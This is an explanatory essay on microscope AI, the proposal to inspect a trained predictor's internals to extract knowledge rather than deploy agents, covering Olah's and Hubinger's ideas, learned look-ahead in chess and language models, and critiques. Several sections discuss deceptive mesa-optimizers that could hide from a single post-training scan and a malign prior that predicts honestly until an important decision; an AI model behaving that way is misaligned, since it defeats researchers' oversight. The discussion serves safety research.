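# Microscope AI and the use of interpretability to extract scientific knowledge from trained models

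## The proposal: study the model instead of letting it act

Microscope AI is a proposal for benefiting from very capable AI systems without letting them act. Researchers would train a neural network to predict some body of data, examine its internals to work out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. They hope to avoid using agents, systems that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, because they can act wrongly, and possibly faster than anyone can step in.

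The proposal dates from 2019, but it rests on the older observation that a network must learn something about data to predict it well. Some of what it learns may be new to the people who trained it.

### What a predictive model holds

A predictive model is a neural network trained to predict data, such as the next word of a text or the next letter of a DNA sequence. It starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with roughly random values. A training program gives it an example, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds the predictions become good, even though nobody has written in any rules about grammar or genes.

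Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative models with ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but nobody can say at a precise level why a generative model picks one word over another when it summarizes a financial document. Amodei describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah, whose work is also the source of microscope AI.

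When an input passes through a trained network, each layer of artificial neurons computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer. These numbers are the activations, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes as the combination of neurons firing in response to a particular input. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input. If the network has learned to tell one kind of thing from another, the activations they produce must differ somewhere.

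Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, give an example small enough to follow in full. Their model learned from more than 50,000 fonts. It has to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter, which contains 4,096 numbers, from only 40 numbers. Forty numbers cannot store each pixel separately, so the model does well only by using regularities that fonts share. Carter and Nielsen then used the model to build a tool that makes fonts bolder. If z stands for a font's 40 numbers, the tool subtracts the average z of some ordinary fonts from the average z of some bold ones to get b. The bolder version of any font is then z + αb, where α sets how much bolder.

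As the font model makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This preserves the small enclosed space at the top of the letter, which would soon fill in if the model simply thickened every stroke. Professional type designers do the same for legibility, but a layman would be unlikely to guess the rule, and nobody had programmed it into the model.

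Type designers already knew this, which is why the fonts reflected it. But the same process picks up accidental patterns in the data along with principles. Carter and Nielsen mention face models in which adding a "smile" direction also makes a face look more feminine, because a larger share of the women than of the men in the training pictures were smiling. Someone who found this link in the network would be wrong to take it for a fact about smiling, since it comes from the particular photographs used for training.

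Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network represents and computes. (Early texts on microscope AI usually say "transparency tools".) One of the field's first clear results came from models that classify images. According to Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, neurons in the middle layers detect buttons, patches of cloth or buildings, and later layers combine these detectors into more sophisticated ones. Most people in the field study a network to debug it or decide whether to trust it, while microscope AI uses the same methods to learn about the data the network was trained on.

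### From telescope to microscope

That turn goes back to *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015), an essay that starts from the fact that each layer of a network holds its own reworked version of the data, called a representation. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and the different digits lie tangled together. After the images pass through one layer of a hundred neurons that has learned to tell digits apart, they fall into much cleaner groups. Nobody can see 784 dimensions, or even a hundred, so Olah drew both versions on a flat page as graphs that link each image to its nearest neighbors.

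He then did something similar with data that no person could take in at once. Google researchers had trained a network that turned every article in the English Wikipedia into a list of numbers. Olah mapped a random sample of these lists with t-SNE, a technique that plots them as points on a page and keeps near neighbors close together where possible. The map had large regions for sports, music, films, species and science. The size of the sports region surprised him at first, but he realized it was probably because individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often get their own articles. He made this small discovery about Wikipedia by looking at the inside of a network. He called the map a proof of concept and doubted that it was very useful.

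From examples like this, Olah drew a comparison that later writers often quote, that a neural network is a bit like a telescope. Watching how a telescope magnifies the sky teaches us something about the telescope, but the remarkable part is what we learn about the stars. He went further and claimed that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". He supported this with an aside that he declined to call a proof. People complain that neural networks are obscure and ask for simpler models that they can understand. But anyone who understood a model that could recognize objects in pictures would, he argued, also understand visual recognition, which nobody does.

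One of Olah's examples shows how easily a feature of the network can be mistaken for a fact about its subject. He looked inside a network that translated English into French, at the point where it had read a whole English sentence and condensed it into a single list of numbers. The sentences clustered mostly by their first word. Olah suggested that this was because the network was about to produce the first French word, so information about the beginning of the sentence was the most useful. The clustering is therefore probably a product of the translation task, not evidence that the first word carries most of a sentence's meaning. Olah, who compares the network to a telescope, describes this as a scratch on the lens. A plot of the activations does not show which patterns are artifacts of this kind, so anyone who uses a network as an instrument has to work that out separately.

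Two years later, Carter and Nielsen proposed using the idea to give people new concepts to think with, as Descartes did in 1637 when he showed how to express geometry in algebra, and as Feynman did with his diagrams of light and matter interacting. They contrasted this with the usual use of computers to outsource thought, where a person asks a question and the machine returns the answer. They also raised the possibility that a powerful enough model might contain generalizations beyond anything people had discovered, which is what makes microscope AI worth arguing about. For example, they asked whether someone could find cubism by exploring a model trained only on paintings from before the cubists. They compared this to physicists using general theory in 1924 to predict a new phase of matter, the Bose-Einstein condensate, but added that the models of 2017 were nowhere near making such discoveries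 possible.

They acknowledged a second gap. The rule about enclosed space stayed implicit in the font model, so a user of their tool could benefit from the rule without learning that it existed. Turning such knowledge into a statement, rule or skill that people can use without the model is a further step, which we can call extraction. In the font case, two people did this the old way, by looking at the letters and noticing the rule.

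The idea reached AI safety researchers in November 2019 through the Alignment Forum, a website where they publish and debate their work. Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) described his understanding of Olah's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Olah, who by then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, commented that the account was pretty accurate. He added that Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

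Olah gave Hubinger four ways interpretability might make AI safer and ranked microscopes last in importance. The first three were auditing a model before release, designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving a model feedback during training on how it reaches its answers. Although Olah is the person most closely associated with microscope AI, he put most of his hope in other approaches because he thought agents would probably outcompete microscopes.

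Olah was more hopeful about reading networks than most of his colleagues. He imagined something like running a compiler backwards to turn a network into code that a person can follow. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the original. In the comments, Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, offered a working test of "faithful": the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of final accuracy. Meeting this test is much harder than finding some neurons that respond to buttons.

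### Microscope, tool and agent

Olah's favorite example of the distinction was Google Translate. As a product it is a tool, or in the older vocabulary an oracle, which people value for its output. The user gets a translation but knows no more French than before. If someone built an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, it would be a microscope. A linguist could look up which shades of meaning the network separates and which contexts change its choice of word, and might never use it to translate anything. An agent would be a system that, when told to win a contract in Lyon, writes, translates and sends the letters by itself.

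The tool and the microscope could be the same network with the same weights, but people use the tool for its outputs and study the microscope to find out what it has learned. Agents also differ in how they are trained. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A commenter on the 2019 post asked Olah whether he was assuming that such systems are generally more dangerous than models that only learn from data. Olah said yes, because they raise a much wider range of concerns about accidents.

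Researchers can also inspect a system that learned to act. The same commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go. Olah guessed, in what he called wild speculation, that it must contain abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could grasp them with effort. Such a project would study a network's internals, as microscope AI proposes, but without the safer training. Its success would be evidence that people can learn from a network's internals, but it would leave open whether they could learn as much from a pure predictor.

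### The two steps

The fullest statement of the proposal is a short chapter in a longer survey. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a procedure with two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data that people want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that the model performs no optimization.
2. Use transparency tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

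"Optimization" here means a search inside the finished network, in which it compares possible outputs or plans and settles on whichever scores best by some standard. Training is itself an optimization process, since it hunts for weights that make the errors small, and that kind is unavoidable. The check concerns what the network does once it has those weights. A network that computes tomorrow's temperature from today's air pressure passes. One that runs through candidate moves internally and keeps the best does not, and on finding anything of the sort the researchers are supposed to halt. (Hubinger considered it an open question whether anyone can draw this line cleanly.)

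The procedure therefore uses interpretability in two steps, and the first is harder. The first step must show that the network contains no search process, so it fails if there is one in a part that nobody managed to read. The second step is useful even when researchers can read only part of the model. Biologists who decode one unfamiliar pattern in a DNA model have learned something new, whatever else the model contains.

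The proposal also became narrower between the two texts. In 2019 Hubinger wrote that people could apply the insights "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". The 2020 version includes only human decisions. Under the looser 2019 wording, a program could extract a rule from the network and pass it to another machine, which could act on it thousands of times an hour without anyone having understood it. The stricter wording requires a person to understand anything the model has learned before it can be used. This keeps people in charge of every action, but it limits the benefit to what they can absorb and have time to decide. Hubinger warned that he had selected the versions in his survey for analysis and that a proposal's proponents might describe it differently. Still, he assessed the strict version, which is what "microscope AI" normally means.

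### Four criteria

Hubinger used the same four questions to evaluate all eleven proposals. Two are about safety, and the other two are about whether a safe system would be useful while others are building unsafe ones. In his first proposal, which illustrates the questions well, developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent in a simulated world that rewards cooperation, honesty and following instructions, then inspect the agent for signs of deception.

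*Outer alignment* concerns whether people would like a model that pursued exactly what its developers trained it for. In the simulated world they might not, because the agents could become cooperative with one another but remain indifferent to humans.

*Inner alignment* is the question of whether training produces such a model. A network can score well throughout training while pursuing some other goal, and in the worst case it behaves well only because it is being tested.

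*Training competitiveness* means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build the system this way without losing that lead. Rich simulations are expensive, and practice in the real world can cost even more.

*Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. An environment that teaches a model honesty may not teach it good decision-making or fine motor control.

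Earlier writers had treated competitiveness as one thing, and Hubinger's paper split it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. The split is useful because a system can be cheap to train but do very little, or be very useful but too expensive for anyone in a hurry. Hubinger wanted proposals to have both kinds because direct safety alone would favor doing nothing, which causes no catastrophe of its own but leaves the world just as exposed to everybody else's AI.

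## The safety argument: a predictor that does not optimize

The safety argument for microscope AI is that training gives a pure predictor no reason to manipulate people. To manipulate people, a system has to choose its outputs for their effect on whoever receives them. Training only reduces the model's prediction error on fixed data. The predictions cannot change that data, and how a reader might respond to them does not affect training. After training, the model takes no actions, and nobody acts on its predictions because the researchers only study its internals. If all of this holds, the model could still mislead the researchers by accident, as the face model did about smiling, but it would have no reason to do so deliberately.

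The argument's weak premise is that the trained network does not model the consequences of its outputs. Researchers decide whether a model can act, but they don't choose the computation that training produces. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger gave the example of a network trained to solve mazes. It might learn rules of thumb about when to turn left or right, or it might take in the whole maze, search through the possible paths and pick the best one. Both kinds of network reach the exit, which is all that training measures.

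A network that searches is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it has an objective of its own. That objective could be reaching the exit, or anything else that happened to lead there in the training mazes. Most proposals for safe AI are ways to give such a network the right objective, but microscope AI is meant to avoid having a mesa-optimizer at all.

### Perfect prediction and the malign prior

Suppose training worked perfectly and produced the best possible predictor. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even this could be dangerous. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, which is an idealized rule for assigning a probability to any string of symbols. The rule considers every possible computer program and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The probability of a string x is then the total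 weight of the programs that print it:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that prints x.

To predict what follows 0101, one compares P(01010) with P(01011). Short programs contribute most of the sum, so the rule favors simple explanations. No real computer can complete the calculation.

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the argument with the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the entire universe from the beginning and then picks out the person. The second program may well be shorter, because the universe may have had a simpler starting state than a room with a person in it, and the rule ignores running time. Other programs simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and these could be shorter still if that universe has simpler physics.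 Its inhabitants may have aims of their own. If they worked out that somebody was using the prior to make an important decision, they could predict accurately until that decision and then shift the prediction in their favor.

Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly and later cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts, because nobody has to write the cheating into it. The program contains only the physics and starting state of a universe, and the inhabitants come up with the plan themselves. He estimated that a suitable universe might take about 16 bytes to specify in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He thought that describing the circumstances of people using the prior for an important decision would take at least a million bytes. These numbers are very rough. For instance, he assumed that a starting pattern of 8 by 8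 cells could give rise to intelligent life.

Critics mostly doubt that the inhabitants could do this. In the discussion at *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, one objected that the inhabitants can't know which part of their world the program reads out as its prediction, so effort and intelligence would do no better than a random guess. Christiano answered that a rule for reading out an ordinary camera on Earth would be complicated too, and that an advanced civilization could control many more-conspicuous signals at once, such as the highest-energy events in its universe. Another objection, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the inhabitants must understand the prior well enough to exploit it, and must do so with less computing power than using the prior takes. A respondent in the same discussion thought such differences in computing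 power were common, since algorithms for the same problem vary widely in efficiency, but agreed that the inhabitants' algorithm would have to be the more efficient one.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025), previously a skeptic, partly accepts the argument. The Solomonoff prior treats the predictor as if it stood outside the world it predicts, and he now thinks this mistake could make the attack possible. However, the attack requires a simple universe where intelligent life evolves fairly quickly, has plenty of computing power and cares a great deal about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

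Hubinger judged outer alignment by how a model would behave if it reached the lowest possible error. Christiano's argument suggests that a predictor with the lowest possible error might contain deceptive optimization, so Hubinger concluded that microscope AI is probably not outer aligned. He didn't reject the proposal, because the argument relies on a limit that no computer can reach, and feasible approximations might be completely fine. A real network also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't simulate a universe.

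A more modest version of the worry doesn't need another universe. Under Wyeth's post, one commenter suggested capping the length and running time of the programs, and pointed out that the predictor's total error stays within a known bound. Another replied that the bound doesn't control when the errors happen. If the search for a good predictor found one with goals of its own, it could predict accurately until a case that mattered and then give a false prediction. Such a predictor would be a mesa-optimizer, which microscope AI relies on interpretability to catch.

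### Halting if any optimization appears

Hubinger's rule is to halt at any sign of optimization. Its advantage is that researchers would only have to establish whether a model contained an internal optimizer. They wouldn't have to work out what the optimizer's objective was, or whether that objective would stay harmless in new situations.

But the rule needs a clear line between modeling the world and optimizing, and some questions blur it. To answer "what is the best action for agent A in state x?", some part of a world model probably has to compare A's options. Hubinger thought that a "pure" world model would have to exclude such questions, estimate the answers without optimizing, or make the optimization safe in some other way. Excluding them is easy for a model of ocean temperatures but much harder for a model of markets or wars, where the data largely record people choosing between options.

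Even if the distinction makes sense, the tools have to find optimization before the model becomes deceptive. In his survey's discussion of agents trained by reinforcement learning, Hubinger doubted that an inspection after training would catch a model that was actively trying to fool the tools. He thought the checks would probably have to be part of training, so that deception never developed. The same reasoning applies to microscope AI, because a single scan of the finished network would come when any deceptive optimizer was most capable of hiding.

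### Search inside trained networks

Hubinger's maze was hypothetical, but researchers have since looked for similar behavior in a strong chess network. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that explores possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off that program to see whether the network could look ahead by itself. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it processes a position once to give a probability for each legal move.

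They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has one best line of play, in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where that third move lands should already matter when it picks the first. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added. Then they copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the correct move became much less likely, that square's original activations had contained information the network needed.

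In layer 10, patching the third move's square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a drop of this size takes a probability from 50% to 13%. The most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to identify the third move's square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

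They traced part of the mechanism to an attention head, a component that passes information between squares. This head often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. When the researchers set the number controlling that connection to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

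This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but optimization in Hubinger's sense also requires comparing alternatives, and Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles to investigate alternative lines in the same network. He reported that the network considers more than one line, and that disrupting the squares involved in one often makes it switch to the other. He also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. The mechanism varied a lot between types of position, and neither study worked out the full algorithm, but the network seems to do something close to search.

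Leela's network learned to look ahead from a prediction task. Jenner and colleagues explain that its developers trained it on records of searches run with an earlier model, so it learned to predict what a search would choose. This is very close to the difficulty Hubinger raises about predicting the best action for agent A. When the data come from a process that weighs options, a network can lower its prediction error by learning to look ahead, even if no one trains it to act.

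The network's final moves don't always reveal its look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would favor if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, it favored the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose a different move in the end. Under the same selection rules, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in the forgotten puzzles, but the late layers favored safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This result complicates the safety check, because finding a search process inside a network doesn't establish how much that process controls the output.

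The evidence from language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, is weaker. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In their best-known example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the planned rhyme is "rabbit". Suppressing the planned word and inserting another at the line break changed how the second line ended, while doing the same at other positions had no effect.

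Two studies tested how general this is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, developed simpler tests that work across many models, and found that they could steer a rhyme or the answer to a question in advance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which an internal representation counts as planning only if it both causes a particular later word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should write "an" before it instead of "a". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that this ability grew with size. On couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

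A model that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming takes account of what it will write later. But this is very different from predicting how a reader will react, and none of these experiments found a network planning to influence the people studying it. Hubinger's rule, read strictly, would probably still have stopped the training of Leela's network, because it requires researchers to halt at any optimization, including a search over chess moves. A looser rule could permit that kind of search, but researchers would then have to work out what a search was about, which the strict rule was meant to make unnecessary.

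These studies cover games and language, so they don't establish whether models of proteins or DNA contain search. The chess researchers knew the best line in every puzzle and had a good guess about where the network would store it. A biologist wouldn't have that help, and it's hard to say what in a DNA model would correspond to the third move in a chess line. If researchers found nothing, they might have looked in the wrong place. The first step of microscope AI still requires inspecting the model, even though there is a reasonable argument that predicting the next DNA letter gives a network little use for comparing plans.

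### Predictors whose outputs people use

Two later proposals keep the predictor but let people use its outputs, which would spare them much of the work of extracting knowledge from its internals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) suggests treating a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world under given conditions. Researchers could, for instance, describe a situation in which a capable team has spent years on a problem, then have the model predict the team's report.

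The model may predict that a malicious AI wrote the report, and it would then produce what such an AI would write, even though the model itself had no goals. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommended describing situations in which a human author is much more likely. They also discussed how a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts once people read it and act on it. Their strategy still depends on training having produced a predictor.

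Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference system uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help with research or serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

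Both designs give up some of microscope AI's protection. Christiano's argument applies to them because it is about people using predictions to make important decisions, which is what these systems are for. A question-answering predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a short program that asks it which of a thousand actions would make the most money, carries out the top answer and asks again. The predictor might pass every inspection for internal search, because the program around it would do the optimizing.

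## The 2020 doubts about competitiveness and how to test them

A safe predictor reduces the danger from agents only if people use it in place of an agent. Hubinger thought a safe system could help the rest of the world by giving other developers a design to copy, by assisting research on later systems, or by giving its owners enough of an advantage to prevent unsafe projects. All of these require the system to do valuable work at a price a leading team can pay. He expected the predictor itself to be affordable, but was much less sure how much it would cost to extract what it had learned and how much people could do with that knowledge.

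### The cost of reading a predictor

Hubinger cited GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained simply to predict text, as evidence that predictors would be affordable to train. About a month later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast, he added its much larger successor, GPT-3. But microscope AI also requires extracting knowledge from the predictor. Hubinger left open how competitive that step would be, and said it would depend heavily on the transparency tools available.

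His survey mentions another problem when discussing a different proposal, in which overseers inspect a model repeatedly during training. If the model rarely passes, the team can't make progress. Microscope AI has the same problem because the team must halt if it finds any optimization in the network. A team whose networks kept developing something like Leela's look-ahead would keep paying for training runs it had to abandon.

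The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put a rough number on a full explanation. He was replying to a critique of interpretability by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Greenblatt guessed that an explanation in human concepts could be at most about 1,000 times shorter, in bits, than the model it explains. For a model with a trillion parameters, counting roughly one bit per parameter and ten bits per word, this gives

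10¹² ÷ (1,000 × 10) = 10⁸ words,

or about 200,000 pages. He wanted the explanation to be good enough that someone could use it to build a network as capable as the original would have been with 90% of its training. By that standard, he thought the well-known work on neurons that detect curves in images probably captured well under a tenth of what those neurons had learned.

A complete safety check might require reading all 200,000 pages, while a biologist who wants one new rule about genes needs perhaps one page, though she also has to find it. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore a stronger objection to the first step of microscope AI, checking the model for safety, than to the second, extracting knowledge from it.

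Another commenter in the discussion of Segerie's critique doubted that anyone could explain an arbitrary network, because even listing what a circuit does takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 on-off inputs, the list has about a million rows. But this is a worst case, and *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that the algorithms a network can learn are a special class, unlikely to be as scrambled as a deliberately encrypted program.

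### Olah's curve

How hard it is to extract knowledge also depends on how readable models are as they become more capable. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger described a curve Olah liked to draw of interpretability against capability. Interpretability starts high because very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression has one coefficient per input, so it is easy to see which inputs matter.

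The curve then drops. Olah's explanation was that mid-sized networks lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they learn confused approximations instead. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah had seen this in image classifiers, where the stronger InceptionV1 was easier for him to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep rising until around human level, then fall as the concepts, though still crisp, became increasingly alien.

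The final drop in the curve was a guess about models that didn't exist. If it's right, it is a problem for microscope AI, because new knowledge is more likely to be in the alien concepts, which are harder to understand. A model that uses crisp human concepts is easy to interpret, but people may already know most of what it has learned. Hubinger suggested that the drop might disappear if an "amplified" overseer, a person working with AI assistance, interpreted the model. That could help with a safety check, but under the strict version of microscope AI a person would still have to understand the result well enough to act on it.

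### What human understanding could replace

Hubinger called performance competitiveness "perhaps the biggest question mark" about microscope AI. He thought the proposal was unlikely to help with tasks that need fine motor control, because knowing how a hand works doesn't give anyone a surgeon's dexterity. It also wouldn't help when there are too many low-level decisions to afford hiring a person for each one. In the podcast, he gave the example of running a factory, where the decisions may come too quickly for a person to make.

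The case for microscope AI is stronger where a few decisions matter a lot. A chief executive might spend weeks deciding whether to build a plant, and that time costs little compared with a wrong decision. Hubinger thought better understanding might be enough for such work, including some AI research. He added that people might pay extra for a human decision-maker, perhaps because other people find one easier to negotiate with.

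He also thought people could use what they learned from a microscope to build other systems safely, and those systems could then do the work that needs speed or dexterity. Researchers might learn how to control an agent, for example, by studying a predictor trained on data about how AI systems learn. Hubinger compared this with STEM AI, another proposal in his survey, which trains a system only on science, engineering and mathematics problems so that it never has to model people. STEM AI might produce very valuable technology, but it couldn't help align later systems with human wishes, because that requires thinking about humans. Microscope AI doesn't have this restriction, but researchers would still have to learn enough from it in time to influence what gets built next.

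Olah expected agents to outcompete microscopes, but he hadn't entirely given up hope. He thought agents were the default mainly because many people considered them the shortest path to AGI, and that this could change if machine learning shifted from chasing benchmark scores toward understanding models. Olah had founded the journal *Distill* partly so that researchers could earn academic credit for such work, and he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study complicated systems that nobody designed.

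If the field didn't change, he thought microscopes might still be viable for a while if interpretability tools became very good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next. The leaders could then accept being less competitive for long enough to learn how to align agents, or to secure their advantage in some other way. Microscopes wouldn't need to beat agents as long as the lead lasted.

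### Gwern's case for agents

Olah mostly agreed with the writer Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argued against systems that only give people answers and leave the acting to them, but his argument applies even more strongly to microscope AI, whose users don't get answers from the model.

The economic part rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up a process. If people account for a fraction h of the time and machines become s times faster at the rest, the whole process becomes

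1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. However large s gets, this never exceeds 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person supervising a high-frequency trading program causes half of its delay, so the firm can never do better than double its speed. A competitor that removes the person has no such limit.

People can also make the decisions worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players compete with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, he writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and the main job left for people was preparing openings. This would be a bad sign for a microscope user who wanted to play the game, though less so for one who wanted to study openings.

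Gwern considered the second part of his argument more important. He claimed that agents will also learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where a material starts to crack. With randomly placed tests, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the point within 0.001. If it can choose each test, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about 10 tests. Real problems are rarely this simple, but a predictor trained on a fixed dataset can't obtain measurements that the dataset lacks.

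His AI example of this is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Training it to predict human moves produced a professional-level player, and playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should at least match a tool, since it can always choose to only answer questions. He admits this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

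The argument about learning is a problem for microscope AI because a pure predictor may acquire less knowledge than an agent. The agent's advantage may be smaller in laboratory science, though, because self-play in Go produces data quickly, while an agent studying cells has to wait for experiments. People can also choose the experiments, train a predictor on the results and interpret the predictor before choosing the next ones. This would keep the AI passive, but people would again be the bottleneck.

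Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow the adoption of agents. He also lists Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically anyway. Gwern still expected the pressure toward agents to persist. In 2020, before the research agents of 2025 and 2026 existed, Hubinger could say little about how strong that pressure was.

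### Segerie's critique and the replies

Segerie repeated Gwern's point about incentives and then questioned whether a microscope would reveal anything new. He wrote that interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world. His main example was a study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess. According to Segerie, the study tested only for concepts that the conventional chess program Stockfish already used, and produced no fundamental insight into the game. He added that Go players had learned a great deal from programs by studying their moves and evaluations, without needing to read the weights.

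Segerie also gave a more general argument, which he labeled fuzzy. If a fact is written down on the internet, people can look it up without a microscope. If it isn't there in any form, someone has to experiment or think actively to find it, and he argued that a system which does this is an agent. That leaves facts that are implicit in the data but not written down, and he accepted that training might find some of these. But even great mathematicians explore actively, so he suspected that a model able to make deep discoveries by passive learning would surpass Ramanujan and perhaps be too dangerous to build.

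The comparison with mathematicians is weak when the data come from nature. Someone who only reads textbooks mostly learns what their authors knew, while a network trained on DNA from thousands of species learns from data that no author has interpreted. The need for experiments doesn't settle whether microscope AI can be competitive either, because people can do the experiments. One participant in the discussion was struck that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had learned a model of the game. This supports the idea that predictors learn structure nobody gave them, but everyone involved already knew how Othello works, so it doesn't show that people can extract new knowledge from a network.

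Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to Segerie's way of reasoning. He wrote that breakthroughs open up uses that are hard to imagine beforehand, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research, and that people have to examine each program's specific difficulties. Ngo replied that interpretability already had the marks of a promising science, with deep problems, surprising phenomena and quick feedback from experiments.

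Most of the replies defended interpretability for other purposes. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind hoped it would provide building blocks for new safety techniques. One commenter valued interpretability as a source of concepts for safety research but was not optimistic about microscope AI, partly because future models might be organized very differently inside. Microscope AI wasn't Segerie's main target either. When the moderator asked for his strongest argument in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a public debate the following month, he began with the difficulty of detecting deception.

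Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that he now thought interpretability was more feasible. He mainly credited sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Better tools resolve some of his doubts about reading a network, but they don't change the economic argument.

### Four tests

These doubts can be turned into four questions to ask of any project that opens up a model to learn from it:

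1. *Is the knowledge new?* Finding a textbook concept inside a network is a useful check on the method, but it gives people nothing new to act on. This was Segerie's complaint about the AlphaZero study.
2. *Can people extract it at a bearable cost?* The cost includes failed searches and the experiments needed to rule out artifacts, as well as the final successful analysis. Hubinger left this question open, and Olah's curve suggests that it may get harder as the knowledge gets more interesting.
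3. *Did opening the model add anything?* The comparison is with ordinary statistics on the same data, and with studying the model's outputs, as Go players do.
4. *Does the resulting understanding replace running a model or agent?* Hubinger and Gwern doubted this most. A project passes if people can do the job with what they have learned, about as well and as cheaply as they could by running the system.

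A project can do well on the first three and still fail the last. Suppose a company trains a network to predict from yeast DNA how much of a useful enzyme the yeast will make. Two researchers spend a month examining its activations and find a feature that responds to a pair of short sequences only when they are ten letters apart. No biologist has described this pattern. Earlier statistical work and a large set of test predictions had not revealed it, because nobody had thought to vary the spacing. The researchers then build the pattern into living yeast, and enzyme production doubles.

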